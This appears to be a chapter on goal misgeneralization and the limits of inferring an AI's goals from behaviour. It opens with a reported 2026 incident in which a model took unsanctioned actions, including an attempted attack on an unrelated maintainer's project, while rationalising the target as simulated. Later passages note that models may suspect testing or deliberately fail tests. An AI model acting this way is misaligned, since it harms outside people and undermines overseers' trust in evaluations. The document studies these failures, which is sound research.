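A July 2026 case let researchers compare what a frontier model could work out with what it did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

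During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated. If it sincerely believed this, the failure might be a factual mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and made as many as 16 edits, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model each version and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

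After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

The answers show that the model could draw the right conclusion from the information in its summary, so ignorance of the facts is a poor explanation for the attacks in the heavily edited replays. The model was also able to hold back, since the explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples. This instruction had a much larger effect than evidence of harm.

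It is less clear what the model considered while it acted. A direct question draws attention to harm, which a model working on a difficult task may never consider. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have used what it knew about the harm, much as Gemini 1.5 Pro could measure blocks carefully but didn't. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models.

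Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing its task. They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One kind, for example, inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The maintainer was real, which weakens this one-sidedness as evidence, because bad arguments are more likely to turn up in support of a false conclusion. Replays with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model also makes bad arguments in the other direction. Mythos 5 also gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because a lack of ability can't easily explain it.

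The incident resembles goal misgeneralization if "complete the task" has replaced "complete the task within its limits" as the model's goal. The researchers suggest that the model's training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training. The replays also began when the model was already about to attack, so the 100% rate covers only what it did from then on, not how often it would reach that point.

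To see how common such conduct is, they built 100 simulated security exercises and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage of an attack on an outside party, and the main reason it gave in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Reached the last stage | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
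| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at 0% may have stopped for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of the task. In this evaluation, a lack of skill can make a model look well behaved. An experimenter could remove the obstacles in the simulation and see whether GPT-5.5 then proceeds. The same test would tell us less about Opus 5.5, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected they were being tested for alignment.

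## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A recording of a maze run shows only where the mouse went, so the experimenter has to infer from it both the mouse's goal and how well the mouse turns goals into moves. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be good at pursuing something else, or very bad at pursuing cheese. Extra runs help less in telling these apart than one might expect.

### A good corner-seeker or a bad cheese-seeker

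*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this problem as a theorem. The paper considers an AI system trying to learn people's preferences by watching them, but the basic result holds for any policy. It describes an agent as a reward function $R$ paired with a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The pair explains the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

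For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward is. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so collecting more runs can't fix this.

A mouse in a corridor of five squares illustrates the difficulty. In training, the cheese is always on square 5, at the right-hand end, and the mouse learns to go there. In the test, the cheese is on square 1, and the mouse starts on square 3 and goes right again. At least five combinations of goal and competence would explain this behaviour.

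| Description | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled corner-seeker | 1 for reaching square 5 | Maximises the return |
| Backwards corner-avoider | −1 for reaching square 5 | Minimises the return |
| Reflex | None | Always moves right |
| Lover of moving right | 1 for each move to the right | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Erratic cheese-seeker | 1 for reaching the cheese | Heads for the cheese if it is on square 5 and away from it if it is on square 1 |

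The corner-seeker, which has kept its skill but has the wrong goal, makes the same moves as the erratic cheese-seeker, which has the right goal but has lost its skill.

An obvious reply is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. Any pair that explains a policy contains enough information to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. "Always output this policy, whatever the reward" adds almost nothing to the policy, so it is close to the minimum. A reward for doing whatever the policy does is also close. Reversing both the reward and the planner costs only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't choose between a goal and its opposite. (Program lengths depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any pair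 look simple.)

They also argue that a sensible description of a person is far more complex than these degenerate ones, since it has to record the size of every bias. This is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative evidence. It seems less true of a mouse. "Take the shortest route to the corner" is a short program, and if the mouse follows it exactly, the sensible pair is about as simple as any other. Simplicity is then no reason to either reject or prefer the sensible pair.

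Choosing between explanations of the same behaviour requires something other than simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's preferences, so they must share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. An experimenter has better grounds for such assumptions about a trained network than about a stranger, because the experimenter knows the network's training history. Training rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese, and it is hard to see why that would produce a planner that runs away from cheese in only one position.

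New layouts also help, provided the experimenter limits what a planner may contain. Suppose the corridor now bends, so that the route to the corner begins with a move to the left. A skilled corner-seeker turns left, while the reflex doesn't. If the mouse turns left, we can still call it an erratic cheese-seeker only by adding another exception to its planner. After enough layouts, these exceptions amount to instructions for reaching the corner, and we may as well drop the cheese because it plays no part in the predictions. This argument assumes that a planner shouldn't have a destination built in. That seems a very reasonable assumption in a maze, although, as the theorem shows, no observation forces anyone to accept it.

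No such test can rule out the backwards corner-avoider, because it always makes the same moves as the skilled corner-seeker. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the same theorem, calls such accounts "prediction-identical", and no data will change their relative probability. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to satisfy the agent's preferences, but little for diagnosing a failure, since the mouse has the skill to reach the corner on both accounts.

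Behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. Arghal and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on inferring rewards, list four: the environment is fully observable, the agent maximises its utility optimally, it generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. A maze experiment meets the conditions on observability and design. But the experimenter can't assume perfect generalisation, because the experiment is meant to test whether the agent's skills carried over.

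### Evidence that isn't in the moves

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player called Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win money, and call if she estimates from the cards that her chance of winning is above 50%. Or she may want her opponent Bob to win, so that he feels flattered, and call if she estimates from his behaviour that her chance is below 50%. Because her hand is strong and Bob seems confident, both algorithms lead her to call.

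Someone who could read the algorithm could tell the two apart, if its variables mean what their names suggest. The cheese-tracking channels in the maze network are evidence of this kind, and researchers had to edit those channels to establish what they meant. Brief fine-tuning can also provide evidence that the theorem doesn't cover, because the theorem assumes a fixed policy. Two mice that make identical moves may need very different amounts of training to learn to fetch cheese.

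Arghal and colleagues give another reason to examine the internals of more capable systems. A system with the wrong goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so serves that goal. Its test behaviour would then be a poor guide to both its goal and its skill. A small maze-running network is very unlikely to do this, but a language model that often suspects it is being tested might.

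### Naming the goal after the failure

Langosco and colleagues propose a goal that the agent may be pursuing in each of their main experiments, such as reaching the top right corner or gathering keys. They acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour, but consider a plausible proxy enough for their purposes. That standard is fair for showing that goal misgeneralization can happen, but too weak for diagnosing a particular failure, because an experimenter who has already watched the agent can nearly always think of something it was good at.

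Suppose a mouse has no stable goal and ends each run in one of 20 dead ends, chosen at random. After one run, the experimenter can name the dead end it reached as its goal, and the run will fit that goal perfectly. If the experimenter commits to that goal before the next run, the mouse has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the same dead end. It has a 1 in 8,000 chance of doing so three times in a row. The experimenter should therefore write down the candidate goal and the score that would count as success before running the levels that test it.

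Several of the studies did something close to this. Langosco and colleagues tested "move right" against "reach the wall" in CoinRun, but ran no comparable test of the corner goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their two cheese games around the corner and the dish, so they had specified the proxy goals before any agent failed. Mini and colleagues checked their account of the maze agent on mazes they had not used to fit it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* predicted held-out choices between objects.

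Adding a condition to a hypothesised goal, such as "reach the corner unless the cheese is close", can make it fit behaviour it failed to predict. The revised goal may be correct, as a mixed goal probably is for the agent that Mini and colleagues studied. But researchers need to test it on new levels, because they used the old ones to revise it.

### How low is a low reward?

The definition by Langosco and colleagues requires that "test reward is low" without saying how low, as Marklund and colleagues point out. They add that Shah and colleagues don't formally specify a reference value either, although two of their examples show a random policy's performance.

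The choice of reference can change the verdict on a single agent. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues' CoinRun agent collected 82% as many coins as the agent they retrained to seek them, which does not suggest failure. It looks much worse on a scale from their random program (0) to the retrained agent (1), where it scores only 0.22. It did rather well compared with having no agent, in which case no coins would be collected.

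Marklund and colleagues turn their no-agent baseline into a scale of harm. At one end is this *baseline value*, $V^{\emptyset}$. At the other is the *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$, the return from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, that sequence is independent of the designer's reward function and comes from the simplest possible distribution, such as picking every state at random. A performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

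$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

where $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\eta=0$ the agent has done no better than no agent, and at $\eta=1$ it has wiped out everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

The paper's worked example is a 48-by-48 grid with one square the designer likes and another the designer dislikes. People have already moved the state towards the good square and will keep improving it if nobody deploys an agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that earned 7 would do slight harm, with $\eta$ about 0.1, and one that earned 3.9 would undo half the benefit.

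They considered and rejected other reference points. The worst possible return describes a malicious agent, whereas the usual worry is an agent that causes harm as a by-product. Random actions may be harmless in one environment and disastrous in another. They also tried the return from a highly competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal, but this depends on what such an agent happens to do in each environment.

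The definition of "catastrophic" from Marklund and colleagues doesn't supply the missing threshold for the maze. They say it is meaningful only when the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. In the maze, the baseline value is 0 because nobody collects the cheese without a mouse, and the orthogonal value can't be lower because the game has no negative rewards. The definition also measures damage from any cause, so an agent that has lost its skills could qualify as catastrophic too. Regret is more useful for diagnosis, with a threshold that the experimenter sets before the test. It would also help to report whether the diagnosis changes at half or double that threshold.

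### Predicting the next environment

An experimenter who has settled on a goal will want to know what the agent will do in places nobody has tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much past behaviour can reveal about this. They make four main assumptions:

- The system acts as if it had a world model, a set of causes and effects that guides its choices.
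- The model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.
- The system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.
- The observer can see the decisions, the circumstances and the utility that resulted.

These are generous assumptions, since they describe a competent agent with a known goal. Even so, the observer often can't predict its choice.

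In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and 40% of the training patients have the reading $Z=1$. Among those patients, all did well with treatment 1 and half did well with treatment 0. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's reading to 1. The training results don't settle which treatment is better for them, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond with a reading of 1, and they may differ in hidden ways. The success rate after the change could be anywhere from 40% to 100% for treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% for treatment 0. A grounded AI might believe that the rates are 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, or 40% and 80%. Both beliefs fit the training data perfectly, but they lead to opposite choices.

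For a case like this, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

$$P_1(Z=1,Y=1)+P_0(Z=1,Y=0)-1>0$$

where $Y=1$ is a good outcome and the subscript is the treatment. Here the left side is $0.4+0.2-1=-0.4$. It could be positive only if the new condition had been common in training. If the two probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.7, for example, it would be 0.5, and the AI would certainly choose treatment 1.

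In the mouse example, if the cheese was almost never on the left in training, both probabilities are close to zero and the left-hand side is close to −1, its lowest possible value. The observer then cannot tell from training behaviour whether the mouse will go left. Other theorems in the paper show that data from several training environments narrow the range of possible choices, but that no choice can be ruled out if the observer knows only which variables will change and not how.

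Bellot and colleagues then consider an observer who does not know the AI's goal, the case that matters most for goal misgeneralization. Suppose the AI maximises a proxy $Y^*$ rather than the observed outcome. If nothing connects the two, past behaviour places no limit on what the AI will do next. If the proxy is favourable in at least 90% of the cases where the true outcome is good, the lower limit in the medical example is −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the goal is known and −1 when there is no information.

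These limits are less severe in a controlled maze. The medical example depends on hidden differences between patients, whereas a maze that the mouse can see in full has few hidden causes, and moving the cheese doesn't change where the passages lead. Bellot and colleagues show that causal knowledge of this sort can narrow the range. More importantly, their theorems are about predicting behaviour in an environment where nobody has yet watched the agent, but the maze experimenter can move the cheese and watch what the mouse does. The theorems do limit the step from those mazes to the next kind of change, and that step can be very large when a language-model agent moves from a simulated test to real systems.

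### Does the goal depend on who is looking?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue on philosophical grounds in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, and so "cannot claim to be an objective measure" of the system itself. They mainly criticise the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour.

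Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve goals that the agent's actions cannot affect. In a grid without cheese, a random walk is as good a way to get cheese as a purposeful one. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero when an agent can't affect the utility, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse "affects" it depends on how one models the situation. They accept that measures that first estimate an agent's capabilities, as Everitt and colleagues' does, could in theory handle such cases. In maze experiments the problem is minor, because the experimenter can discard levels where the cheese is missing or walled off.

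Their point about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might not go if it could eat the cheese only later. Each extra condition makes a slightly different goal, and no finite set of tests separates them all. But a diagnosis doesn't need the exact goal, so the experimenter has to separate only those goals that would change the verdict. For example, "reach the corner" and "reach the corner within 200 moves" both explain why the mouse left the cheese, and both imply the same skill.

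If two mice compete for the cheese and can watch each other, the best move for one depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects. The calculation soon becomes intractable. Most of the maze and platform experiments avoid this problem by having only one agent. The sphere experiments had two, but the bot's role as expert or anti-expert determined its route, so the agent probably had little strategy to anticipate. A security exercise in which people respond to the agent would be much harder to analyse.

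Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right, the result isn't arbitrary just because it depends on a model. Two experimenters who use the same list of goals, planner and levels will compute the same scores from the same runs. They may disagree about whether those were the right choices, which is a good reason to publish the choices.

### What a strict definition would require

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets a much higher standard for capability than the experiments do. In its definition of goal misgeneralization, being *robustly capable* with respect to an objective means having an optimal policy under every distribution shift in the set considered. The definition applies this standard to both the training objective $U$ in training and the unintended objective $\tilde U$ afterwards.

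The paper proves that if $U$ and $\tilde U$ have the same optimal policies throughout training, but pursuing $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$ somewhere outside training, then a training method that may produce any robustly capable agent may produce one that misgeneralizes. The result doesn't give a probability of this happening. It also requires the optimal policies to match exactly in training, and they would no longer match if even a few training mazes had the cheese away from the corner.

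No real agent is perfectly optimal, so an experimenter would have to allow some tolerance. With $G$ for regret, $\varepsilon$ for the largest regret that still counts as capable and $C$ for the smallest that counts as very poor, the test becomes

$$G^{U}\le\varepsilon\ \text{ in training},\qquad G^{\tilde U}\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ G^{U}\ge C\ \text{ after the shift}$$

The experimenter needs the best achievable return under both objectives, and has to use the same $\tilde U$ for every new distribution. Since the definition covers all of the chosen shifts, each kind of shift needs its own result, not just an average over them. Testing every level is impossible, but if the mouse passes on all 300 levels drawn at random from one distribution, its failure rate there is probably below 1%.

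Whether an agent counts as robustly capable depends on which shifts are tested as well as on its scores. The CoinRun agent kept its skills when the coin moved but lost them when the contrast changed. It could satisfy the definition only for the first change, and it would be false to call it "robustly capable" without naming the shifts.

The definition also allows any alternative objective, so even the mouse that pushes against a wall could meet it unless the experimenter restricts $\tilde U$ in advance. The definition does not require that the agent could still have pursued $U$ after the shift, so meeting it is not enough to satisfy Shah and colleagues' criterion.
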